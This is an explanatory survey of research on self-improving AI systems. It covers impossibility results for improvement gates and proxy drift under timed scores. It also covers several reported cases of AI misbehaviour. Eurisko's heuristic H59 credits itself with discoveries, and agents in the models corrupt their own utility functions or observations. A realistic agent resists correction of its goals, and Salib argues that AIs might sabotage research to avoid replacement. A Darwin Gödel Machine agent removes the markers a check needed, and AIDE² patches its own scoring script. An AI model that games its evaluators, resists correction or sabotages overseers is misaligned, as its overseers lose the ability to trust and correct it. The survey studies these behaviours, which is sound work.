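Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. They start from a case in which ordinary agents would want to change themselves. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates on the result refuses. If such an agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would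 become one that pays, so its design doesn't tile.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory avoids this by taking the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to modify itself.

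This assumption leaves out many of the reasons for building a self-improving system. Under it, faster code is worth no more than slower code that leads to the same behaviour. The agent also works out its whole policy in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later version of itself. The theorem shows that the agent has no motive to change, but not that its changes are improvements.

Another version of the theory chooses one action at a time, but it can get stuck on a worse option. Suppose an agent has to press a green or a red button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it expects to earn more by pressing red, even though pressing green twice would pay more. Such an agent would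 benefit from changing how it makes decisions.

Demski and colleagues rule out such cases in one of their theorems with an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They describe their results as preliminary sketches. *Seeking Collaborators*, an online post about the research programme, also acknowledges that the work is far from giving non-obvious advice to people who build AI systems.

A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators* asks whether the obstacle has to be overcome. Developers could keep part of the learning algorithm fixed and let the rest become very capable. The system would then not have to approve a replacement for its own gate, but it also could not improve the fixed part.

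### A program that is good only if the gate rejects it

A fixed gate can still make wrong decisions. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether any automatic gate can be both sound and complete, accepting every improvement and nothing else. They require the gate to always reach a decision, since one that runs forever is useless.

A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be both for all possible programs, even if the true score is very simple. In their proof, J is 1 if a program stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

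Let the current program p output 0, so that J(p) = 0. The candidate q does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts the proposal, q outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects the proposal, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then J(q) = 0 and the change is not an improvement, so the gate is unsound. If it rejects q, then J(q) = 1 and the change would have been an improvement, so the gate is incomplete. Because the gate always reaches a decision, q always produces an output.

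The program q needs its own code to submit itself to the gate, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The argument also works for more complicated scores, such as success rates or expected rewards. It requires only that the score depend on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and that some program score higher than another.

Moser and colleagues describe the result as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem from 1953. Under that theorem, if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. They claim no new mathematical techniques, but they add an explicit program that defeats a given gate and further results about searching for improvements. They also provide versions of their three main theorems in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

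The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't rule out self-improvement or gates that work well on the programs a real system proposes. The improvement missed in the proof is also easy to replace, because a sound gate that rejects q can still accept a program that simply outputs 1, which has the same score. Schmidhuber made a related point in his discussion of the Gödel machine, noting that Rice's theorem covers infinite classes of functions, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events during its life.

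A developer therefore has to choose which guarantee to give up, or restrict the programs the system may propose. A gate that accepts only proven improvements gives up completeness. Under the simple score above, proving an improvement means showing that the new program outputs 1 and the old one doesn't. A gate can confirm that the new program outputs 1 by running it until it stops. But if the old program runs forever without producing an output, no finite run can show this, and no fixed, sound proof system can prove it in every such case.

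Moser and colleagues show that no program can list every genuine improvement. They conclude that any gate based on a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many genuine improvements. If it missed only finitely many, a designer could add those to the gate, and a program could then list them all.

### Searching, randomness and secrecy

Moser and colleagues prove that it is also impossible in general to find one improvement among the candidates whenever there is one, even if the search program can read the proposer's code. A system that could do this might not need to judge every possible change.

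They construct a proposer whose list contains one special candidate, followed by endless copies of the current program. The special candidate runs the search program on this list. If the search program chooses the special candidate, the candidate outputs 0. Otherwise it outputs 1. The search program then has three options, and all of them fail:

| What the search program returns | True score of the special candidate | Result |
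|---|---|---|
| The special candidate | 0 | It accepts a change that is not an improvement |
| A copy of the current program | 1 | It accepts a change that is not an improvement |
| Nothing | 1 | It misses an improvement |

Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses at most 10 coins before deciding, and accepts any improvement with a probability of at least 2/3 and any other change with a probability of at most 1/3. An ordinary program could run this gate on all 1,024 sequences of coin tosses. If the gate accepted at least 683 times, the change would be an improvement, and if it accepted at most 341 times, it would not. This program would be a sound and complete gate without any randomness, which the earlier theorem rules out. The argument works for any number of coin tosses, as long as the gate always finishes.

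Statistical gates such as the one by Cai and colleagues are consistent with this result. They limit the probability of accepting a bad change on a given mix of tasks, but they may reject some good ones.

Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for a proposer to construct a candidate that defeats the gate, but such a candidate still exists, so the gate is not both sound and complete. The proposer can also learn to predict the gate's decisions by seeing which changes pass or reading a reviewer's comments. Letting the gate remember earlier proposals doesn't solve the problem, because in each state of its memory some candidate defeats it. Neither does dividing the work among several AI agents, since one program can simulate them all.

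The construction fails if the candidates can't depend on the gate in any way. Moser and colleagues consider this a strong restriction, because it rules out feedback from earlier decisions as well as access to the code. Their theorems also don't cover a gate that consults a person, since such a gate is not a program, but a person might still make the wrong decision.

### Tests with a time limit

The impossibility results depend on programs that can run for an unlimited time. Practical tests have a time limit. Let the timed score be 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A gate can always compute this score by running the program for T steps.

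Moser and colleagues prove that a search program can then be sound, and can find an improvement whenever there is one among the candidates it examines. The search needs limits on the number of candidates and on the time the proposer takes to generate each one. With 100 candidates, and a million steps to generate each one and another million to test it, the search takes about 201 million steps, including one test of the current program.

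The program q no longer defeats the gate. To find out whether the search program will choose it, q has to run the search program, which runs programs for up to T steps each. This takes more than T steps, so q reaches the time limit before it produces an output and scores 0. The limits can differ between rounds, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

For an agent that interacts with an environment, a time limit alone isn't enough, so Moser and colleagues also assume a finite set of actions and observations, a limit on computation at each step, and known probabilities and rewards that are exact fractions. The gate can then calculate the expected reward by going through every possible history. With two possible observations per step, a 20-step episode has about a million histories. With 10 observations, it has 10²⁰, far too many to check one by one.

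If the probabilities or rewards can be arbitrary real numbers, a program may be unable to determine whether two scores are exactly equal, however precisely it approximates them. The acceptance test can still be sound if it requires the new score to be higher by a fixed margin.

### How every accepted update can lower the true score

These guarantees apply only to the timed score. Moser and colleagues show how the timed score can rise in every round while the true score falls. The report's term for this is proxy drift.

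Take an agent that can solve six tasks, each of them too slowly for the time limit. Its true score is 6 because it eventually solves them all, but its timed score is 0. Each update makes the agent fast on one task and makes it fail another:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
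| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate measures the timed score correctly and accepts all three updates because each raises it by 1. With 100 tasks, the same construction allows 50 updates, which raise the timed score from 0 to 50 and lower the true score from 100 to 50.

None of these updates involves luck, and no candidate has to run the gate or refer to itself. In the earlier examples of selection bias, the winning candidate looked better than it was. Here the timed score never overrates an agent, because a task solved within the limit also counts towards the true score, but it does underrate the earlier versions. It underrates the original by 6 and the final version by 0, so an apparent gain of 3 becomes a true change of 3 − 6 = −3. None of these updates would have passed the 2e inequality, since e would have to be at least 6.

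The example shows that drift is possible but not how common it is. It also assumes that slow answers are as valuable as fast ones. If users never wait beyond the time limit, the timed score is the true score and the agent has improved.

A longer time limit can reveal the drift. Suppose the usual limit is one minute and the slow answers take just over a minute. With a two-minute limit, the four versions would score 6, 5, 4 and 3. Moser and colleagues recommend using the short limit for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. They leave open how fast drift could grow if the proposer adapts to the timing of these checks. The longer test should also include an earlier version of the agent, because the latest version's score of 3 doesn't show that the original could solve all six tasks.

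## When the system can change its own evaluator

Proxy drift can happen even when the evaluator works as designed. A system that can change its own evaluator can raise its score more directly without improving. One of the earliest self-modifying programs did this in the early 1980s.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat wrote the program Eurisko at Stanford University to discover new concepts and new heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. Lenat used it to design fleets for a war game and lay out three-dimensional computer chips. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so one heuristic could rewrite another.

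Every concept and heuristic in Eurisko had a rating called its Worth. According to *Eurisko, the Computer With a Mind of Its Own*, an article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, ratings went up to 1,000, and a weapon called the energy gun started at 500 but later fell to 100. Each concept also had a record of its creator, which was always Lenat at first but increasingly one of Eurisko's own heuristics.

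Eurisko could catch some bad changes by tracking their results. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a heuristic that applied only when several conditions held at once. Eurisko tried to generalise it by requiring only one of those conditions. The new version passed a quick relevance check much more often, but it passed a fuller check in no additional cases. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics to prevent similar changes.

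Another new heuristic, H59, quickly reached a rating of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't at first see what made it so good. He then found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its rating rose even though it had contributed nothing to the discoveries.

Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he put in it. He finally moved a small amount of code to a protected level that the rest of the system could not modify.

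A second bug arose during one experiment, when Eurisko created a rule to delete all machine-made heuristics, which the rule rated as terrible. The problem ended without intervention because Eurisko happened to delete this rule among the first.

Protecting code also prevents the system from improving it. This may not have been a great loss for Eurisko. Lenat had hoped the program would improve the code that controlled what it worked on, but its attempts always produced bugs.

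Protection has to cover the records that the evaluator reads as well as its code. If the evaluator gives credit to every name on a list of discoverers, a heuristic that can edit the list can add its own name and raise its rating, even if the code is protected.

### Three ways to value a changed self

Eurisko's heuristics did not plan ahead. An agent that plans ahead can predict what would happen if it changed its evaluator, and whether it makes the change then depends on how it values that future.

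*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies this decision in a mathematical model. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. The utility function is the agent's evaluator and scores each step between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the agent's original utility function, which they assume captures what the designers want.

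In this model, a policy specifies what the agent would do after every possible history, so an agent that updates its value estimates as it learns is still following the same policy. It modifies itself only if it changes the rule by which it learns and acts.

The paper's main example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and receives a reward for winning. The program finds a bug that lets it enter a command instead of a move. The command replaces the program's utility function with one that always returns 1.

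Suppose the program earns an average of 0.6 per step by its original utility function, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it never changes, its value is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it enters the command, it has no reason to play well from the next step on, and earns only 0.1 per step by the original standard. The true value of this change is 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. Three kinds of agent would judge the choice differently:

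| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Current or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The current one | Current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The current one | Future | 6 | 1.5 |

A **hedonistic** agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. After the change, every step scores 1, for a total of 10, so the agent enters the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that no policy scores higher than this one by a hedonistic agent's own measure. In the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep its high utility, and people might find it hard to stop. It might instead become indifferent to being shut down.

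An **ignorant** agent judges the future by its current utility function but doesn't account for how a self-modification will change its later actions. It expects to go on playing chess as before, so both options appear worth 6 and it may choose either. Designers can easily build such an agent by assuming that its actions affect only the outside world. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and damage its computer, because it makes predictions as if the computer will keep working.

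A **realistic** agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts how its changed self would act. Because its changed self would play bad chess, it doesn't enter the command.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts is equally good in the situations it reaches. Suppose the current version acts optimally and considers a successor that would do worse after some observation. Because every possible observation has positive probability in the model, switching would have lower expected value than keeping the original policy, so the agent won't switch. Any successor it chooses must therefore also act optimally, and the same argument applies to the next change.

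"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its self-modifications and judges them by its current utility function.

This result rules out decline but does not guarantee progress, because the agent is already optimal at the start. Faster code has no value unless it leads to different actions, as in one of the tiling results of Demski and colleagues. The result also requires the agent to know which of its actions would modify it and to work out their consequences without error.

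A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If they intended it to learn better goals over time, it may remove its ability to do so, because it judges any other goals to be worse by its current ones. It may also stop exploring. Occasional random actions can correct an agent's false beliefs, as they do for the modified version of Self-AIXI, but each one usually lowers the agent's expected utility, so a realistic agent has a reason to remove them.

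### The delusion box

Keeping the utility function fixed does not stop an agent from altering the information that goes into it. Suppose another bug lets the chess program make the software report a win at every step. If the program's utility is the reward it receives, its current utility function assigns 10 to this and 6 to playing chess, so a realistic agent would exploit the bug. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover this case.

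Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already studied it using an imaginary device called a delusion box. The device sits between the environment and the agent's sensors, and the agent can program it to change any observation before it arrives. They consider four idealised agents:

- A reinforcement learning agent programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
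- A goal-seeking agent, which judges success by its observations, has the box produce the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success.
- An agent that seeks to predict its observations correctly makes the box produce a simple, predictable sequence.
- An agent that seeks knowledge does not use the box consistently, because it learns little from observations it has written itself.

The reinforcement learning agent can choose to use the box without being certain that it exists. Ring and Orseau calculate that the agent will use it, at the latest, once it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. For r = 0.6, this threshold is about 71 percent.

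The paper then considers an environment that can change the agent's code too. In a simplified case, the agent gets the maximum reward at every step as long as its code remains intact, and the only other program it could become gets no reward. The best policy for the reinforcement learning agent is then the same as for an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code.

Ring and Orseau add that a Gödel machine would not prevent use of the box. If the machine's utility is the reward it receives, it could correctly prove that using the box is beneficial. A sound gate would not block this change, because the change does raise the score that the gate checks.

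*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* argues for most of these claims without fully proving them. The 2011 paper proposes that an agent should learn a model of its environment and calculate utility from the model instead of directly from its observations. A chess program built this way would assign utility to winning the game that its model describes. It would gain nothing by faking the report of a win, as long as the model correctly represents both the game and the bug. A knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box without this remedy, but most people who build an AI system want it to do something other than learn.

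### When the agent makes small mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) ask what happens if the agent is only nearly perfect. It may choose slightly suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, hold slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future too heavily.

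With a discount factor of 0.9, no agent can gain or lose more than 10. The table gives bounds on the loss for three of these imperfections, each with an error of 0.01:

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss from the current step on |
|---|---|
| Utility function off by up to 0.01 per step | 0.2 at any time |
| Predicted probabilities off by up to 0.01 (total variation distance) | 1.65 at any time |
| Chosen action worth up to 0.01 less than the best, at the start | 0.01 at first, 0.1 after 22 steps, 1 after 44 steps, 10 after 66 steps |

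In the last row, an agent that starts within a thousandth of the maximum value can end up losing everything. The loss after n steps is at most 0.01/0.9ⁿ, up to the maximum of 10, and Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound.

The decline happens because the agent gives little weight to the distant future. Suppose it can earn 1 or 0 at each step, discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, and considers a successor that will choose correctly for 66 steps and wrongly ever after. Today, the wrong choices lower the successor's value by only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or just under 0.01. This is within the agent's margin of error, so it may accept the successor. After the 66 steps, the same wrong choices lower the successor's value by the full 10.

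An agent that always stayed within 0.01 of the best action but could not modify itself would avoid this. At step 67 it would face the choice again, and the loss from choosing wrongly forever would by then be far more than 0.01. Self-modification lets the agent commit to the wrong choice early, when the loss still looks negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum loss is 100, and the bound takes more than 900 steps to reach it.

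Self-modification doesn't worsen errors in an agent's goals or beliefs if the agent optimises perfectly. A perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function chooses a successor that pursues the same slightly wrong goals equally well. The bounds for perfect optimisers with such errors are the same whether or not they can modify themselves.

A constant loss can still be very large. Suppose an agent uses a discount factor of 0.99 when the correct one is 0.999. It can earn 1 per step for the first 69 steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for the first 69 steps and 1 per step afterwards. The agent slightly prefers the first option. With the correct discount factor, the first option is worth about 67 and the second about 933. The agent therefore loses more than 860 out of a possible 1,000, although its estimate is off by less than 0.01.

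If an agent has several of these imperfections, even a small error in choosing actions is enough to allow exponential decline. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and many agents may do much better. They assume that the agent can make any self-modification at any time and that no person intervenes. They also leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to change itself, since its reasoning about them could be wrong too.

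Whether the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If people care that little about what happens after 66 steps, the loss is small. But designers often use discounting only because planning far ahead is too hard, and then the later loss counts in full. A possible safeguard is to test each new version from its own starting point, without discounting for the time that has already passed. If every version stays within 0.01 of the optimum on that test, the loss can't build up, but the test has to remain outside the agent's control.

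### Would an AI want a stronger successor?

A realistic agent accepts a successor only if it expects the successor to serve the agent's current goals well. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that this requirement may give a capable AI a good reason not to improve itself. The paper responds to a common view that almost any AI would try to become more capable, because greater capability helps with almost any goal.

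That view usually goes with the concern that people can't reliably give a very capable AI the goals they want, and that an AI with different goals would compete with them for resources. Salib points out that an AI faces the same danger from a stronger successor. Suppose staying as it is would be worth 6 to the AI, a successor with the same goals would be worth 9, and one with different goals would be worth 1. Replacing itself is then worthwhile only if the successor has more than a 62.5 percent chance of sharing its goals.

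The AI might try to ensure this by training its successor with the same reward function. Salib replies that training can produce goals that differ from the reward. An AI that earned rewards for making paper clips may have learned to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same rewards, may discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure.

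Experiments have produced such mismatches. In one that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so the AI learned to collect them all. In a later environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, although it needed only half of them.

Salib then asks in what order an AI is likely to become able to improve itself, to recognise the risk, and to give a successor its own goals. He expects it to recognise the risk first, because that requires only understanding that a stronger system might have different goals, while improving itself also requires the ability to do advanced machine learning research. Controlling a successor's goals should be hardest, because most ways of building a more capable AI don't control its goals. He therefore predicts that self-improvement will pause at roughly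 human level, at least if the AIs get to decide. If controlling goals turned out to be easier than improving capabilities, an AI would have less to fear from self-improvement, but people would also find it easier to make AI safe.

An AI could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself. Salib objects that if the AI's goal is to maximise the amount of metal it personally bends, each copy becomes a competitor. He says faster hardware would be less risky, but building it might require many actions people could notice, and a much faster AI might develop new priorities.

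His argument is weaker for small changes that the AI can check. If it replaces a subroutine with a faster one that gives the same outputs, its goals aren't in doubt. A long series of such changes could add up to a large improvement. The AI may be able to prove that some of them are safe, but requiring proof for every change leads to the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) warn in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that an agent that can't reason about itself well enough can't make even obviously good self-modifications.

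An AI that refuses to improve may also lose out if others continue. Suppose the AI expects a rival or a newer model to displace it, so that staying the same is worth only 3. It should then accept the successor if the chance that the successor shares its goals is above 25 percent. Salib recognises that competition could push AIs to improve against their wishes, but answers that only a few AIs may be capable of self-improvement, and that they may be able to cooperate by showing one another their code. AIs' reluctance to improve themselves could also be dangerous, because they might sabotage people's research to prevent stronger AIs from replacing them.

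The argument applies only to AIs that judge possible successors by their own goals. Salib excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI. The argument also doesn't cover an automated loop that keeps any change with a higher test score, because the loop doesn't judge successors by its own goals. An AI that does can still misjudge them. For example, the nearly perfect agent that Tětek and colleagues describe may accept a successor whose failures lie far enough in the future.

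### Cheating on evaluations

A system doesn't need to reason about its future to exploit an evaluator. Salib cites a 2008 study of game-playing programs whose training penalised them for dying. Some learned complicated sequences of actions that crashed the game just before they would have lost. By 2024, Google DeepMind's list of cases in which AI systems met a stated objective in an unintended way had 83 entries. In many such cases, the system leaves the evaluator unchanged and exploits a gap in what the evaluator checks.

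How the gate scores cheating can determine which changes a self-improving system keeps. Suppose a coding agent honestly solves 50 tasks out of 100, and an edit makes it fail five of those and cheat successfully on 20 others. If the gate counts cheating as success, the score rises to 65 and the gate accepts the edit. If it counts cheating as failure and detects every case, the score falls to 45 and it rejects the edit. But if it misses half the cases, the score is 55 and it accepts the edit even though the agent has become worse.

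## Agents that rewrite their own code and keep what scores better

Most self-modifying systems built so far rely on tests instead of proofs. Schmidhuber and his colleagues developed an early example in the 1990s, the success-story algorithm, which can undo a change long after accepting it.

### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber's *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* describes an algorithm for a learner that can modify its own policy, including the part that makes the modifications. Before each change, the learner saves the old version on a stack, a list from which it removes the newest entry first. From time to time, it checks its changes and undoes a change if reward per unit of time has not increased since the change was made.

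Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let c₁, c₂, …, c_k be the times of the changes still in force, oldest first. *A Comprehensive Overview and Survey of Recent Advances in Meta-Learning* (2020) gives the criterion as

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(c₁))/(t − c₁) < … < (R(t) − R(c_k))/(t − c_k).

The criterion compares averages of reward per step. The first average covers the learner's whole life, and each later one covers the time since one of the changes. Each average must be higher than the one before it. If the criterion fails, the learner undoes the newest change and checks again.

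Suppose a learner makes changes after steps 20, 50 and 80. It earns 1 per step before the first change, 2 per step between the first and second, 3 between the second and third, and 2.5 after the third. At step 100, its record is as follows:

| Measured from | Reward since then | Steps | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 220 | 100 | 2.2 |
| First change | 200 | 80 | 2.5 |
| Second change | 140 | 50 | 2.8 |
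| Third change | 50 | 20 | 2.5 |

The third change fails because 2.5 is less than 2.8, so the learner undoes it. The other two meet the criterion and stay.

Changes that were kept can still fail later. If the next 50 steps bring in only 1 each, the averages at step 150 are 1.8 overall, 1.92 since the first change and 1.90 since the second. Because 1.90 is lower than 1.92, the learner now undoes the second change too.

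Measuring each change up to the present also gives it credit for later changes that it made possible. A change that brings no reward itself may help the learner find a better change, if no check removes it first. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* describes this as a basis for "learning how to learn".

After each check, the algorithm guarantees that the average reward since each surviving change is higher than the average since the previous surviving change. It doesn't guarantee that the changes caused the increase, because the learner runs only once and can't find out what would have happened without them. It may discard a good change if rewards fall because the environment became harder, and it can keep a useless one if the environment becomes easier. The algorithm also guarantees nothing about future rewards.

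In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber acknowledges that the algorithm doesn't necessarily favour changes that are provably optimal. He also reports that learners using it relied entirely on self-modification to solve a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe.

### STOP

Developers can copy an agent built on a language model and run each version on the same tasks, so they don't have to judge a change from one continuous run. Zelikman, Lorch, Mackey and Kalai introduced a system that works this way, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), in 2023. It starts with a short program called an improver, which takes another program and a scoring function, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. STOP then runs the improver on the improver's own code.

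STOP scores an improver by how well the programs it produces perform on a set of tasks. The researchers chose the tasks and the scoring functions. The language model's weights stay fixed, so the system can change only the code that calls the model.

With GPT-4, the improver's average performance on held-out problems rose over successive rounds, and the improved version also beat the original on tasks not used to develop it. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell. If every proposal is worse than the current program, even a perfect evaluator can't prevent a decline unless the system can keep the current program.

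### The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) lets a coding agent edit its whole codebase. In the version that *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* analyses, a typical round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents.
2. It picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. A reasoning model, o1, reads the record of that attempt and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
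3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implements the proposal in its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. Agents that work can join the archive and become parents.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to σ(10(s − 0.5))/(1 + c), where s is its score, c is its number of children and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A childless agent that scores 50 percent has a weight of 0.5. After four children, its weight is 0.1, slightly below the 0.12 of a childless agent that scores 30 percent. The system therefore keeps returning to weaker agents, which may lead to better ones. Individual changes can lower the score, but the best recorded score never falls.

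The developers chose the benchmark and the rules of the archive. The best score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 percent in their main run, but reached only 39 percent when the initial agent made all the edits to its descendants. Scores on SWE-bench also guided which agents were selected as parents, so the 50 percent is not a held-out result. The developers also report that the improvements carried over to other language models and to another coding benchmark.

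In a separate experiment, the developers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem, by removing the markers that the check needed to detect such claims.

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, but a high-scoring agent may not have the best descendants. Suppose agent A scores 40 and its three children score 41, 40 and 39, while agent B scores 35 and its children score 38, 42 and 45. B's children score higher on average, even though B scores lower than A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper (2025), from a group that includes Schmidhuber, found that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would become, so its system chooses parents by the combined results of their descendants.

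This system also edits a coding agent's code and uses benchmarks that people chose. Its developers report that it found better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine with less computing time. They evolved one agent using GPT-5 mini and tested it with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of problems, where it matched the best officially verified result for an agent designed by people.

### Hyperagents

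A coding agent that gets better at programming may also get better at editing itself. But an agent that improves in another field, such as reviewing scientific papers, doesn't learn to rewrite code by doing so. Hyperagents (2026), from researchers at Meta, the University of British Columbia and elsewhere, therefore lets agents also rewrite the code that modifies them.

The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports the developers' test results:

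| Task | First agent | After self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (Polyglot) | 0.084 | 0.267 |
| Predicting whether a conference will accept a paper | 0.0 | 0.710 |
| Designing rewards for a four-legged robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |

The programming result was about as good as the original Darwin Gödel Machine's. The rise from 0 in paper review looks larger than it is. Random guessing between "accept" and "reject" would often be right, so a score of 0 suggests that the first agent wasn't giving usable answers. An existing system that scored 0.630 is a fairer comparison.

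The agents built their own tools for recording results and storing lessons from earlier versions. One agent detected that 94 percent of its verdicts were "accept" and corrected this. When the developers kept the part that makes modifications from changing, the agents improved little or not at all. Removing the archive had a similar effect.

The developers then moved agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds of self-modification on this task, the transferred agents had produced agents with a gain of 0.630, while the initial agents and those from the original Darwin Gödel Machine had produced no gain. This is evidence that the system had improved its method of making changes as well as its performance on the first tasks. In a further test over several rounds, the transferred agents again had a higher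 median score, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### AIDE²

The company Weco announced AIDE² in July 2026 and described it in a September paper, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for a given task, such as training a machine learning model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code.

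The research agent gets a public score for each solution it tries. The outer loop uses private data to score only the solution the agent finally submits, and averages these scores over all the tasks. It keeps a rewrite if this average is higher than that of every earlier version. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had a better public score than the version they were meant to replace, so the loop might have accepted them if it had used public scores.

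In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. A rewrite needs no minimum gain to be accepted, so a lucky score could make a worse version the starting point for the next rewrite, as Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge.

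The gains also appeared on four benchmarks that had no influence on the selection. The table compares the original agent, the best versions after 47 and 85 steps, and the engineers' agent, with one standard error for each result:

| Benchmark | Original | Step 47 | Step 85 | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
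| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final version did better than the original on all four, although the weather result comes from three runs of a single task. It clearly beat the engineers' agent on programming contests, but the differences on the two machine learning benchmarks are small compared with the error. The last two accepted rewrites came after step 47 and brought a clear further gain only on programming contests. All these figures come from Weco.

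Some of the changes have a plausible explanation. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and added the full history of its attempts to its prompts. The final version switches between five strategies and reads only a short summary, so its prompts were about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. This left more of the budget for trying solutions.

Another change in the final version is a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score. The rule does nothing because it preserves the order of the candidates. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice. A gate based only on the total score can't remove such a rule if it came with other changes that helped.

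The system also altered part of its own evaluation. On one task, the private scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent patched it. Srikanth and colleagues stress that the agent repaired the fault and did not exploit it. But some of the rise in the average may come from this patch instead of better research, and an agent that can repair a scoring script might also be able to damage it. The patch can't explain the gains on the four other benchmarks, which use different tasks.

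Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They asked agents to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and then used these kernels to train real models. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it crashed during training or kept less than half the speed gain it had shown in isolation. The rate fell from 55 percent for the original agent to 32 percent for the final version, although the selection process did not measure reward hacking. At the time of the announcement, the newsletter theinnermostloop (2026) reported the figures as 63 and 34 percent in *Welcome to July 15, 2026*.

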